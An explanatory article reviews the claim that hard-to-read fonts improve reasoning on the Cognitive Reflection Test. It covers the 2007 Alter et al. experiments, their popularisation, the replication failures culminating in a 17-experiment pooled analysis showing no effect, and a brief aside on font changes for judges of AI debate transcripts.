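# Do hard-to-read fonts make people think harder? The disfluency effect, its failed replications, and the case of AI debate transcripts

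## Ease of reading, first answers and the Cognitive Reflection Test

The disfluency effect is the supposed tendency of people to reason better when text is hard to read. The proposed explanation is that a poor font makes reading feel like work, readers take this feeling as a sign that the problem is difficult, and they then check an answer they would otherwise have accepted. Adam Alter and three colleagues reported the effect in 2007, and popular books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, brought it to a wide audience. *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 7,367 participants in all, and found no benefit. The question still matters for supervising AI. In one proposal, two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and changing the transcript's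 typeface would be a very easy way to make that judge more careful, if it worked.

### The feeling of ease and where it comes from

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease during mental work such as recognising a word, remembering a name or making a choice. Disfluency is the feeling of difficulty. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a 2024 paper on aesthetic judgement, traces the idea to William James, who wrote of feelings of effort, familiarity and rightness at the fringe of mental activity. People rely on such feelings because they are often correct, though they are occasionally badly wrong. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, a 2024 study of misinformation, gives the example of students leaving an exam, who guess how well they did from how easy it felt.

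A text can feel hard because of how it looks or sounds, as with faint print, an awkward font, bad handwriting or an unfamiliar accent. Psychologists call ease of this kind perceptual fluency, and they call difficulty that comes from appearance or sound alone perceptual disfluency. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping meaning, and it suffers when a sentence is convoluted, an argument is muddled or the reader knows nothing about the subject. Memory also contributes, since a fact may come back at once or only after a search. The reader's state matters too. Schwarz et al. (2021), reviewing several decades of experiments, list sleep deprivation, multitasking, depression and poverty among the conditions that slow people's thinking and make things feel harder. Even tensing the muscle that furrows the brow makes a task seem more difficult.

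All these causes produce much the same feeling. Someone who struggles with a page may be tired, the lamp may be dim, or the argument may be incoherent. People are quick to notice the struggle but poor at tracing its cause, so they tend to settle on the first plausible explanation, usually one suggested by the question they are answering. Psychologists call this error misattribution, and Schwarz (2013), in *Metacognition*, describes experiments that show it running in both directions. Participants mistook new material for something they had seen before when the experimenters displayed it clearly or for a long time. Other participants, looking at material they really had seen before, thought it was clearer or stayed on the screen longer.

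Such self-monitoring is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. A familiar example is the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue. This monitoring is partly accurate, since people who cannot recall an answer can still predict, better than chance, whether they would recognize it in a list. The disfluency effect is a claim about metacognition because a font adds no information about the problem, so it can help only by changing how hard the problem seems.

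Feelings lose their influence once people recognise where they come from. Schwarz et al. cite an experiment in which difficulty with a text stopped affecting readers' judgements when they realised that the font was the cause, and an older one in which a bad mood stopped affecting people's judgements when they attributed it to the rain. To have an effect, a font must therefore be bad enough to slow the reader but not so conspicuous that the reader blames it, which seems to be a narrow range. People also respond more to a change in ease than to a steady level of it, so one badly printed item among clear ones should have more effect than a page set entirely in bad type.

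### Quick answers and checked answers

The case for making text hard to read depends on a distinction between two ways of reaching an answer. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates it with two tasks. Recognising a maths teacher who walks into the classroom is instant and takes no effort. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places (138.43) takes concentration, a learned method and the will to apply it. Psychologists often call the quick, effortless process System 1 or intuition, and the slow, deliberate one System 2 or analytic thinking. The two-system picture is in dispute, partly because people often know quite well how they arrived at a supposedly automatic answer, as Nick Byrd explains in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*.

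Intuition can mislead people when a problem brings to mind a quick answer that is wrong. Such an answer is a lure if it is tempting but a little checking would show the mistake. The square root of 19,163 has no lure, because no number springs to mind.

How quickly an answer comes to mind is separate from how easy the question is to read. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) uses the term "answer fluency" for how easily a person can produce an answer. A good lure has high answer fluency almost by definition. Printing the question in small grey italics may slow down reading, but the wrong answer may still come to mind just as easily once the person has read the question.

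### The three problems

Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. It became the standard test of the claim that hard-to-read fonts make people think harder.

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10. The ball therefore costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

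In the widget problem, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how many minutes 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The pattern 5, 5, 5 suggests 100, 100, 100, so the lure is 100 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes however many machines are running.

The last problem describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake after 48 days, and asks how long the patch takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, because a patch that doubles daily is half its final size one day before the end. The lure is 24 days, which is half of 48, but a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25.

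Frederick had several reasons for thinking that these wrong answers come to mind first. The answers 10, 100 and 24 dominate the mistakes people make. Some people who solved the bat-and-ball problem had crossed out "10 cents" next to their "5 cents", and nobody had done the reverse. People also do much better on a similar problem that invites calculation. If a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more, the bagel costs 12 cents, and no round number comes to mind first.

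Frederick also found that people who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while people who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent. The people who got it right judged the problem harder, which helps explain the hope that making a problem feel harder will improve answers. Frederick suggested that people who had caught themselves about to write 10 cents had learned that the problem contained a trap, and so rated it as harder. If he is right, the sense of difficulty results from checking, and producing that feeling by other means, such as a hard-to-read font, need not make people check.

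### What the test measures

The CRT is short but hard. Of the 3,428 people who took it across Frederick's 35 studies, 33 percent solved none of the problems and 17 percent solved all three. The average was 1.24 correct, ranging from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Frederick proposed that the test measures the "ability or disposition to resist reporting the response that first comes to mind". A person may therefore score low because they don't check their first answer, or because they check it and still can't find the right one.

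Frederick also accepted that reading comprehension and mathematical skill help on the CRT. CRT scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at 0.24 with the verbal part, and at 0.22 with a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between a seven-item version of the CRT and a test of general intelligence.

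These overlaps led some researchers to argue that the CRT is simply a maths test. Two of them, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel, joined Frederick and Kahneman in a study that the two sides designed together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), 4,407 people took an eight-item CRT and answered eight ordinary maths questions without lures. The two scores correlated at 0.75. The CRT was still better than the maths test at predicting people's beliefs, their choices about delay and risk, and their answers to trick questions that needed no maths, while the maths test was better at predicting numeracy. The CRT therefore probably measures both skill with numbers and a readiness to doubt one's first answer, though it is hard to tell how much each contributes to any one person's score.

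Participants in the same study then learned which items they had missed and tried again. Their average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. They still missed about half the items, even though being told an answer is wrong is a far stronger prompt than a hard-to-read font. Byrd describes a similar result for the original bat-and-ball problem, where close to half of the online participants in one set of experiments stuck with 10 cents after reading that it was incorrect. So even a font that did make people stop and think could raise scores only to a limited extent. A correct answer also doesn't prove that someone stopped to think. When Byrd's team had people think aloud while they worked on similar problems, many gave right answers with no sign of reflection, most often on the bat-and-ball problem.

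### Reading the size and certainty of an effect

Most font experiments compare a group reading clear type with a group reading poor type. An invented example can illustrate the three statistical ideas needed to understand these experiments. Suppose the clear-type group averages 1.4 correct answers on the CRT and the poor-type group averages 1.7, a gap of 0.3. Suppose also that the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 1.2 in both groups, about what Meyer and colleagues found in their pooled font experiments.

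Cohen's *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, here 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 would mean that the average person in the poor-type group did better than about 60 percent of the clear-type group, compared with 50 percent if the font made no difference. The same gap gives a larger *d* among people whose scores are more alike, such as students at one selective university, because their standard deviation is smaller.

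A confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment has measured the gap. A 95 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions. Loosely, it is the range of true gaps that fit the data. With 20 people in each group, the interval around the gap of 0.3 runs from about 0.5 fewer correct answers to 1.1 more, so the font might do harm, nothing, or a great deal of good. With 2,000 people in each group, a hundred times as many, the interval is about ten times narrower and runs from 0.23 to 0.37.

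Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Detecting an effect usually means finding a statistically significant gap, one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If the true *d* were 0.25, an experiment with 20 people per group would detect it only about 12 percent of the time. Raising the chance to 80 percent, a common target, would take about 250 people per group. Testing the same people under both conditions takes fewer people. Stewart and colleagues needed only 40 students for an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.45.

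Low power also distorts significant results. The 2007 font experiment on the CRT had 20 people per group, and at that size a gap is significant only if the observed *d* is at least 0.64. Any significant benefit in such a small experiment will therefore look fairly large, even if the true effect is tiny or absent. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the experiment would usually miss a real but modest benefit. The pooled font data give a much more precise estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so any average benefit across the groups that took part is probably trivial.

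## The 2007 experiments and the explanation offered for them

The 2007 font experiment was one of four that Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer, Nicholas Epley and Rebecca Eyre published together that November in *Overcoming Intuition*. In each, they made a task feel harder without changing its content and reported that people relied less on their first impressions. Two experiments used a hard-to-read font, one used poor lettering on a persuasive text, and one had people frown while they worked. They argued that any passing sense of difficulty works as an alarm that sets off analytic thinking.

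### Maths problems in pale grey italics

For Experiment 1 the team recruited 40 Princeton undergraduates at the student campus centre and gave them the three CRT problems on paper. A randomly chosen half got them in black 12-point Myriad Web, an ordinary clean typeface. The other half got the same typeface in 10-point italics and a 10 percent grey, which is very pale on white paper. Students sat alone or in small groups, and the experimenter made sure each worked without help.

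Students with the clear print averaged 1.90 correct answers out of three, and students with the grey print averaged 2.45. Meyer and colleagues give the gap as a *d* of 0.71 with a *p* of .03, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. Each group gave 60 answers. The clear-print group got 22 wrong and the grey-print group got 11 wrong, so the font seemed to halve the errors. With only 40 people, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95 percent interval around the gap of 0.55 runs from roughly 0.05 to 1.05 extra correct answers per person.

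Halving the errors is a large effect for a typeface. In the 2024 study by Meyer, Attali and colleagues, people who were told which problems they had missed corrected under a quarter of their errors. The comparison is rough because those people were much weaker at such problems than the Princeton students. Still, it is odd that pale print would work about twice as well as telling people which answers were wrong.

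### Syllogisms in the same two fonts

Experiment 4 used the same fonts on 41 Princeton students, also at the campus centre, with problems in logic instead of arithmetic. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and the question is whether the conclusion follows. Meyer and colleagues describe the items as belief-bias syllogisms, in which the believability of the conclusion pulls against the logic. A standard illustration runs: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, so people tend to accept the argument, but it doesn't follow from the premises. (Put "cats" in place of "roses" and the fault is obvious.)

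The questionnaire contained six syllogisms. Based on earlier research, Alter and his colleagues expected about 85 percent of people to solve two of them, 50 percent to solve another two, and 20 percent to solve the last two. They analysed only the pair of medium difficulty. Students with the grey italics got 64 percent of these right, against 43 percent for students with the clear print.

They dropped the other four items because, they said, shallow thinking is enough for the easy ones and even careful thinking often fails on the hard ones, so a font could not make much difference to either. That argument is sensible in principle, but Meyer and colleagues point out that the four excluded items did not show the predicted effect. The argument also fits poorly with Experiment 1, where the whole gap came from the widget problem. Only 20 percent of the clear-print group solved that problem, the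 same success rate that counted as too low in Experiment 4.

The statistics are borderline as well. The published result is a *t* of 2.01 with 39 degrees of freedom, where *t* is the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error. That is just below 2.02, the conventional two-sided threshold for significance with a sample of this size. The paper reports *p* < .05, but a two-sided test gives about .051. The difference of a thousandth matters little in itself.

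Experiment 4 included a sensible check on mood. Ugly print might put people in a bad mood, and psychologists had already linked low mood with more careful reasoning, so the font could have worked through mood rather than a sense of difficulty. The students rated their mood from 1 (very sad) to 7 (very happy). The averages were 4.50 with clear print and 4.29 with grey print, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. Controlling for mood did not reduce the font's apparent benefit.

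How strongly the two font experiments support each other depends on how big the real effect is. If the true *d* were 0.25, two experiments this small would both detect it only about once in 70 attempts. So either the real effect was very large, or the results owed a good deal to luck and the choice of which items to count. We cannot tell which from the 2007 data.

### A frown and a neglected base rate

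Pale print slows reading, and someone who reads slowly might understand the problem better even if the feeling of difficulty doesn't prompt them to think harder. Experiment 3 avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged and having participants furrow their brows while making a judgement. The method came from earlier work, reviewed by Schwarz et al., in which people who tensed the brow muscle found it harder to recall examples of their own behaviour, think of arguments and recognise names.

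The judgement concerned base rates, meaning how common something is before one knows anything about the particular case. People tend to neglect base rates when they have a vivid description to go on. In the classic demonstration, from 1973, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a graduate student called Tom W as bright, orderly, dull in his writing and not much interested in other people, and asked which subject he was likely to be studying. People favoured computer science and engineering because Tom fitted the stereotype, although far more students at the time were in the humanities and education.

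An example with invented numbers shows why this is a mistake. Suppose 3 percent of graduate students study computer science and 21 percent study social science, and the description fits 60 percent of the computer scientists but only 15 percent of the social scientists. Out of 1,000 students, 30 are computer scientists, 18 of whom fit the description, and 210 are social scientists, about 32 of whom fit. Tom is still more likely to be a social scientist, even though the description is four times as likely to fit a computer scientist. The stereotype makes computer science the tempting answer, and the way to check it is to ask how many students are in each field.

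Alter and his colleagues reported that people who furrowed their brows were less influenced by the quick answer. Kahneman describes what is evidently the same experiment in the Tom W. chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. According to the reading notes on that chapter at Margin Notes, the participants were Harvard students, and the comparison group puffed out their cheeks, an equally odd expression. The frowning students gave significantly more weight to base rates.

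This makes slow reading an unlikely explanation for that result. But people frown both when they concentrate and when they are annoyed, so frowning might make them concentrate out of habit, or put them in a bad mood, without making the problem seem any harder. The cheek-puffing rules out the oddness of the instruction as the cause, but little else.

### What a reviewer says and how expert the reviewer seems

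The CRT, the syllogisms and the Tom W problem each have a better answer that a reader could work out alone, but Experiment 2 was about persuasion. In *Disfluency*, a talk for the website Edge, Alter (2013) describes the task as reading a review of an MP3 player. Readers can make the effort to consider what the review says about the product, or they can rely on what psychologists who study persuasion call peripheral cues, superficial signs such as the brand and whether the reviewer seems to know the subject. Alter and his colleagues reported that when the review was in hard-to-read lettering, people relied less on these cues and paid more attention to the content.

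Of the four experiments, this one is the closest to judging an argument. Someone reading a debate between two AI systems usually knows less than either of them and often can't check the answer directly, as one can with the bat-and-ball problem, so it is easy to side with whichever debater sounds more expert. If a harder-to-read transcript shifted judges' attention from how the debaters sound to what they argue, it would help judges where they are weakest and take almost no effort to produce.

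But a review of a music player has no correct verdict, so the experiment could show that readers changed what they relied on but couldn't show whether their judgments became more accurate. Ignoring the reviewer isn't always an improvement either, since a reviewer who seems to know the subject often does, and a non-expert who follows the content closely can fall for a well-made bad argument. The reverse result is also plausible, because people may give less weight to whatever is hard to take in. A hard-to-read font would then weaken the effect of a review's content without changing the reader's impression of the reviewer.

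Alter's talk gives further reasons for caution, although he presents them as separate findings. He reports that people judge a moral transgression more severely when the account of it is hard to read, and that difficulty makes things feel remote, so that people think about them in broader terms. People asked in a hard-to-read format to describe New York were more likely to offer something like "a playground for the rich and famous" than to mention the boroughs or the population. A judge affected in these ways might be harsher and vaguer, and so worse at checking the steps of an argument. Alter does not discuss how these tendencies fit with the closer attention to detail reported in Experiment 2.

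### From hard reading to better answers

Difficulty, in Alter's account, is a signal that you understand something less well than you should. People who get the CRT in a poor font assume that the task is harder, have a bit less confidence in their first response, take time to reconsider it, and so do better. Written out as steps, with what an experiment ought to find if each one happens, the explanation looks like this:

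| What happens in the reader | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Notices that the reading is difficult | People rate the print as harder to read |
| Blames the problem and not the print | People rate the problem itself as harder, and the effect disappears if someone points out the bad font |
| Trusts the first answer less | Lower confidence in the first answer |
| Spends longer checking | More time on the problem than slow reading alone would add |
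| Answers better | Fewer lures and more correct answers, among people able to solve the problem |

The scores that made the 2007 paper famous are direct evidence only for the bottom row. The theory predicts higher scores in the poor-font group, but several other things could also produce them, including slower reading and chance. To support the explanation, researchers would also need to find lower confidence and more time spent checking. If confidence stayed the same, the proposed alarm would not have gone off, even if scores rose.

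Response time is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Poor print takes longer to read even for someone who then writes down 10 cents without another thought, so a few extra seconds are weak evidence of harder thinking. Meyer and colleagues also suggest that people may spend extra time defending their first answer, which would lengthen the response without changing accuracy or confidence.

The step from blaming the problem to doubting the answer is probably the weakest. A reader can believe a problem is hard and still feel sure of the answer, particularly if it came to mind at once. Relatedly, critics of the theory argue in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring and control of reasoning* (2013) that answer fluency and ease of reading affect thought differently.

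Alter offers a broader reason for believing that ease misleads people. When asked how well they could explain how a bicycle works, people rate themselves eight to ten out of ten, because bicycles are familiar and the parts are easy to name. Then they try to explain it and quickly find that they can't. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is good evidence that easy thoughts can inflate people's sense of what they know. But in this case people discover the gap because they are asked for an explanation, and it doesn't follow that grey type would have the same effect.

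A theory with this many steps should also produce modest effects, because some readers will drop out at each one. Some won't be bothered by the print, others will blame the printer, and others will check the sum and get it wrong again. Each of the five steps would have to succeed about 87 percent of the time on average for a font to remove half of a group's errors this way, as it seemed to do in Experiment 1 (0.87⁵ is about 0.5). If each step succeeded 60 percent of the time, which is still generous, the font would remove about 8 percent of the errors, or roughly two of the clear-print group's 22. An experiment on 40 people would have almost no chance of detecting that effect.

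Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley later relaxed the last step. In a 2013 reply to critics, they argued that difficulty prompts analytic thinking but does not always improve accuracy, because extra thought helps only people who are able to use it. This concession is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test by scores alone, so tests have to rely more on its predictions about confidence and time.

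### How the result reached the public

Most people who know about the experiment learned of it from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He chose a striking way to report Experiment 1, giving the share of students who made at least one mistake. That share was 90 percent when the problems were in a normal font and 35 percent when the font was barely legible. Both figures are correct, and correspond to 18 of 20 students and 7 of 20.

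These percentages also make the effect look much bigger than the average scores do. They count everyone who made at least one mistake, so a student with two correct answers out of three counts the same as a student with none. The groups differ by 55 percentage points on that measure. Counted answer by answer, the clear-print group got 63 percent right and the grey-print group 82 percent, a gap of about 18 points. Kahneman also drew a general lesson: "Cognitive strain, whatever its source, mobilizes System 2." The four experiments together might suggest that, but one test on 40 students could not establish it.

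Malcolm Gladwell told readers of *David and Goliath* in 2013 that the easiest way to raise people's scores on the test was to make it "just a little bit harder". Alter included the experiment in his book *Drunk Tank Pink* the same year. In the Edge talk he said that a harder font could raise accuracy "pretty dramatically", and a few sentences later that people "tend to do a little bit better". In their 2015 pooled analysis, Meyer and colleagues counted more than 133 academic articles that cited the original paper, and complained that people usually cited the finding without qualification.

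The idea also spread to teaching. The Learning Scientists (2016), a group that writes about the psychology of learning for schools, suggested that less legible fonts could help learners at every level for very little planning time or money. The group later added a note to the post about the pooled analysis. Save My Exams' *Key Study*, a set of revision notes for British school students, teaches a simplified explanation of the 2007 paper, in which the font makes people concentrate on the words and this triggers System 2. It leaves out misattribution, the step in which readers mistake the difficulty of reading the font for difficulty in the problem itself.

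The claim was still circulating in November 2025, when Collins's blog post *The study that just won't die* traced a new appearance in the *Harvard Business Review* to Experiment 1. Collins had been objecting to such uses for almost ten years.

Terence Burnham, an economist at Chapman University, came across Kahneman's account about an hour before teaching a class on a related topic. He made an easy-to-read and a hard-to-read version of the CRT and gave them to his 20 students, who did no better with the hard-to-read one. Burnham sent the data to Frederick, who was already looking into the question, and about three years later they published the pooled analysis with eight co-authors.

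## Replications on the Cognitive Reflection Test, 2013 to 2021

While Burnham and Frederick were gathering their data, Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013) published a much larger attempt to repeat the 2007 results, *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*. They tested reasoning problems similar to the original ones in three independent laboratories and found no overall effect of hard-to-read print on accuracy. Three of their samples took the CRT.

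### Three samples and a benefit for the most able

At the Technion, a technical university in Israel, 150 people solved the problems on paper. The researchers recruited them on lawns, in libraries and in faculty lobbies, and replaced anyone who already knew one of the problems. To choose the poor font, they had 20 people rate several candidates. Fourteen rated the chosen font "legible with effort", which is roughly the difficulty at which the theory predicts an effect. People who read the problems in a clear font averaged 1.84 correct answers, and those who read them in the poor font averaged 2.09. The difference of 0.25 is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 13 times in 100.

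The other two samples leaned the opposite way. Among 282 Canadians, recruited mostly through the classified-ad site Kijiji, the average score was 1.17 with clear print and 1.02 with poor print. At the University of Saskatchewan, 164 people took the test on a computer. Those who read teal italics in Curlz MT, a curly novelty typeface, on a green background averaged 0.94, while those who read black Courier on white averaged 1.15. Neither difference is statistically significant. Across all three samples, a total of 596 people, the averages were 1.33 for clear print and 1.26 for poor print.

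Thompson and colleagues did find one sign of a benefit: in the Technion and Saskatchewan samples, where they had a measure of each person's ability, poor print went with higher scores among the most able people only. They pointed out that the 2007 students came from prestigious universities. Perhaps a bad font makes everyone think a little longer, but only very able people turn the extra time into right answers, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

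Across those two samples, however, the clear-print and poor-print groups scored almost the same, 1.48 and 1.49. If the most able people gained from the poor print, the others must have lost enough to cancel the gain. The idea that extra thought is useless to people who can't solve the problem doesn't explain this, because it predicts no change in their scores. Poor print could lower their scores, since someone who struggles with arithmetic may struggle more when the numbers are hard to read, but then a bad font would help some people and hurt others. The pattern also comes from splitting 314 people by ability after the overall comparison had shown no difference, and gaps within small subgroups appear by chance fairly often.

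### The argument over ability

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013) answered their critics in the same issue of *Cognition*, in *Disfluency prompts analytic thinking*. They objected, among other things, that the critics had chosen problems too hard for the participants. The CRT suited students at Harvard and Princeton, they argued, but other participants could not have solved it however long they thought, so a font that made them think longer would not change their scores.

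In *The Search for Moderators in Disfluency Research*, which dealt mostly with fonts in education, Oppenheimer and Alter (2014) argued that the early demonstrations had not fully established when the effect would and would not appear. They proposed the most plausible moderators, or conditions on which the size of an effect depends, including high ability for the CRT result. Kuehl, Eitel and colleagues (2014) replied in the same journal with a short piece, *A Call for an Unbiased Search for Moderators in Disfluency Research*.

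Looking for moderators after a failed replication is reasonable, since no effect in psychology appears everywhere, but it can also protect almost any claim. Two experiments always differ in something, such as the students, the room or the shade of grey, so a defender who picks the difference afterwards will always find one. The proposal that the effect depends on ability deserves more respect than most because it follows from the theory and makes testable predictions. Very able groups should show the effect, and within a mixed group it should grow with ability.

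In their reply, *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) agreed that ability mattered but denied that the problems were too hard. The Technion sample got about two thirds of its answers right, as did the Princeton students, but showed a benefit only among students with the highest entrance-exam scores. So a group that can generally do the problems doesn't necessarily show the effect. Thompson and colleagues also argued that low CRT scores don't mean people lack the skills, because most college students can do the elementary arithmetic and the difficulty is in noticing that the first answer is wrong.

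Each side was partly right. Many people still fail these problems after learning that their first answer was wrong, so their difficulty goes beyond noticing the error. But if noticing is the main obstacle for the rest, a warning should help them, and there should be many such people outside Princeton. An experiment could settle the matter by identifying people who can solve the problems once they stop trusting the intuitive wrong answer, then checking whether the font had helped them. Frederick and Burnham's group, which four members of the Thompson team had joined, did this in the 2015 pooled analysis.

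### Seventeen experiments

Meyer and colleagues combined the 2007 experiment, the three samples from the Thompson paper and 13 new experiments. To avoid missing studies that had found no effect and were never published, they asked on the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making for any published or unpublished attempt to repeat the experiment. Nobody reported another direct replication. The participants included students at Yale, Michigan, Chapman and Georgia Southern, residents of New Haven, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Average scores with clear print ranged from 0.37 out of three at Georgia Southern to 2.27 in one Yale sample, so the pool included both people who found the test very hard and people who found it fairly easy.

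The 3,657 people with clear print averaged 1.43 correct answers, and the 3,710 with poor print averaged 1.42. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found significantly higher scores with poor print. In the other 16, scores with poor print were slightly higher in five, slightly lower in ten, and the same to two decimal places in the largest.

The 95 percent interval for the effect runs from 0.06 fewer to 0.05 more correct answers out of three, or from 2 percentage points worse to 1.7 points better per question. People got about 48 percent of the answers right with clear print, so they would get somewhere between 46 and 49 percent right with poor print. If 100 people took the test, a hard-to-read font might lower their combined total by as many as six correct answers or raise it by as many as five, whereas the 2007 result implied a gain of 55.

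The Mechanical Turk experiment had 5,191 participants, 70 percent of the pooled total. If online workers skim, or if a grey font on their own screens doesn't feel like the grey print on a Princeton handout, their results could mask a benefit that exists elsewhere. But in the other 16 experiments, including the original, the 2,176 participants still averaged 1.57 with clear print and 1.53 with poor print. An analysis that weights every experiment equally also finds no significant effect (*p* = .47).

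Some of the new experiments used other typefaces, such as Mistral or Haettenschweiler, which might have affected their results. But seven copied the two 2007 versions exactly, on paper. Those seven had 999 participants in total, 25 times as many as the 2007 experiment, and the average scores were 1.73 with the black print and 1.71 with the grey.

The poor font was also hard enough to read. On a scale from 1 to 5, Mechanical Turk participants rated the difficulty of reading it at 3.7, and the clear font at 1.8. In 2007, a separate group of 13 raters had given 3.08 and 1.54. A defender of the theory could argue that the online font was so hard to read that readers blamed it for their difficulty, which would break the misattribution the theory depends on. That objection has some force for the teal Curlz and perhaps for the online sample, but none for the seven experiments that copied the original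 type.

Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the 17 results varied more than chance would predict. Even if every experiment measures the same true effect, the results will scatter because each has a limited number of people. Cochran's *Q* compares the actual scatter with this expected amount. For 17 experiments measuring the same effect, *Q* should be near 16, and it was 16.1. The results, including the original study's, therefore show no extra variation for a hidden moderator to explain, although this test can miss a moderator that matters only in a few small samples.

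Chance alone would often produce one striking result among 17 experiments. If a font has no effect, each experiment still has a 2.5 percent probability of showing a significant benefit, and the probability that at least one of 17 does so is about 35 percent (1 − 0.975¹⁷). Here the lucky result seems to have come first, and it was reported before the other experiments existed. Andrew Meyer later learned of another classroom experiment, at Dartmouth, that found a significant benefit, which makes two such results in a slightly longer list of mostly null ones.

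### How the widget problem produced the 2007 result

The original data look different once they are broken down by question. With 20 students in each group, the numbers who answered each problem correctly were these:

| Problem | Clear print | Grey italics |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 16 | 15 |
| Widgets | 4 | 16 |
| Lily pads | 18 | 18 |

In the 2007 experiment, the groups tied on the lily-pad problem, and the grey-print group did worse by one student on the bat-and-ball problem. Writers who retell the experiment often illustrate it with the bat and ball, wrongly implying that the hard-to-read font helped people reject the intuitive answer, "10 cents".

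The whole gap came from the widget problem, which only four of the 20 Princeton students in the clear-print group solved. In Frederick's data on 300 other Princeton students, 50 percent solved it, and in clear-print groups at Yale, between 37 and 68 percent did. Of the populations in the pooled analysis, only Georgia Southern's did worse than those 20 Princeton students. Meyer and colleagues calculated that if 10 of the 20 had solved the problem, matching the rate among other Princeton students, the group's average would have been 2.20, the gap would have shrunk from 0.55 to 0.25, and the *p* value would have been .36 instead of the reported .03. Probably nobody would have published that result or tried to replicate it.

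So six students' answers to one question separate a famous finding from an unremarkable one. In a group of 20, each person's answer moves the group's success rate on a question by five percentage points. A few people who happen to be tired, bad at rates, or sitting in the same half of the room can create a gap that looks like a real effect, and the usual significance test screens out only some of these gaps.

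The published reanalysis can go a step further. The grey-print group's 16 out of 20 was as far above the usual Princeton rate as the clear-print group's 4 was below it. Setting both groups at 50 percent changes the averages to 2.20 for clear print and 2.15 for grey, which eliminates the benefit.

Chance is still a slightly strained explanation. If twenty students each have an even chance of solving a problem, four or fewer will get it right only about six times in 1,000, and 16 or more just as rarely. Both results in one experiment would be much rarer. The 50 percent figure may not suit the students at the campus centre, or the groups may have differed in something besides the print. The grey font may also have helped those students with that problem, but the effect has not reappeared. Across the whole pool, 45 percent of people solved the widget problem in clear print and 46 percent in poor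 print.

Similar gaps on single questions appear elsewhere in the data, but in the opposite direction. Among the Canadians recruited online, 32 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem in clear print and only 16 percent did in poor print. Clear print also did better in a small experiment with 71 New Haven residents. When Meyer and colleagues excluded those who had seen the problems before, the clear-print group averaged 0.41 correct answers and the poor-print group 0.04, with a *p* value of .03, the same as in the Princeton study. If a psychologist had run this experiment first and stopped there, popular books might now warn that hard-to-read fonts keep people from thinking. A theory to explain that result would have been just as easy to invent, for example that the effort of reading uses up attention that the problem needs.

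### Does the font help people who are able to benefit?

The pooled data allowed several checks of the ability proposal, the simplest of which was to look at students as strongly selected as those at Princeton. Four of the experiments tested a total of 623 Yale students during term, who averaged 2.16 with clear print and 2.09 with poor print. These students were clearly able to do the problems, and there was no sign that the poor print helped them.

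A better check measures ability separately from the CRT. In the Mechanical Turk experiment and one of the Yale experiments, participants also completed six items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of general intelligence. Each item shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the person picks the missing piece from eight options. If the proposal is right, the advantage of the hard-to-read font should grow as Raven's scores rise. Across more than 5,100 people, the estimated interaction between font and Raven's score was close to zero and very slightly in the opposite direction (*p* = .76). The hard-to-read font did not raise CRT scores at any level of Raven's score.

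The same analysis with self-reported SAT maths scores, for about 1,250 people, gave an interaction of 0.0003 of a correct answer per SAT point, or about 0.03 of a question per 100 points. This was in the predicted direction, but it was tiny and could easily be due to chance (*p* = .48). Educational attainment made no difference either.

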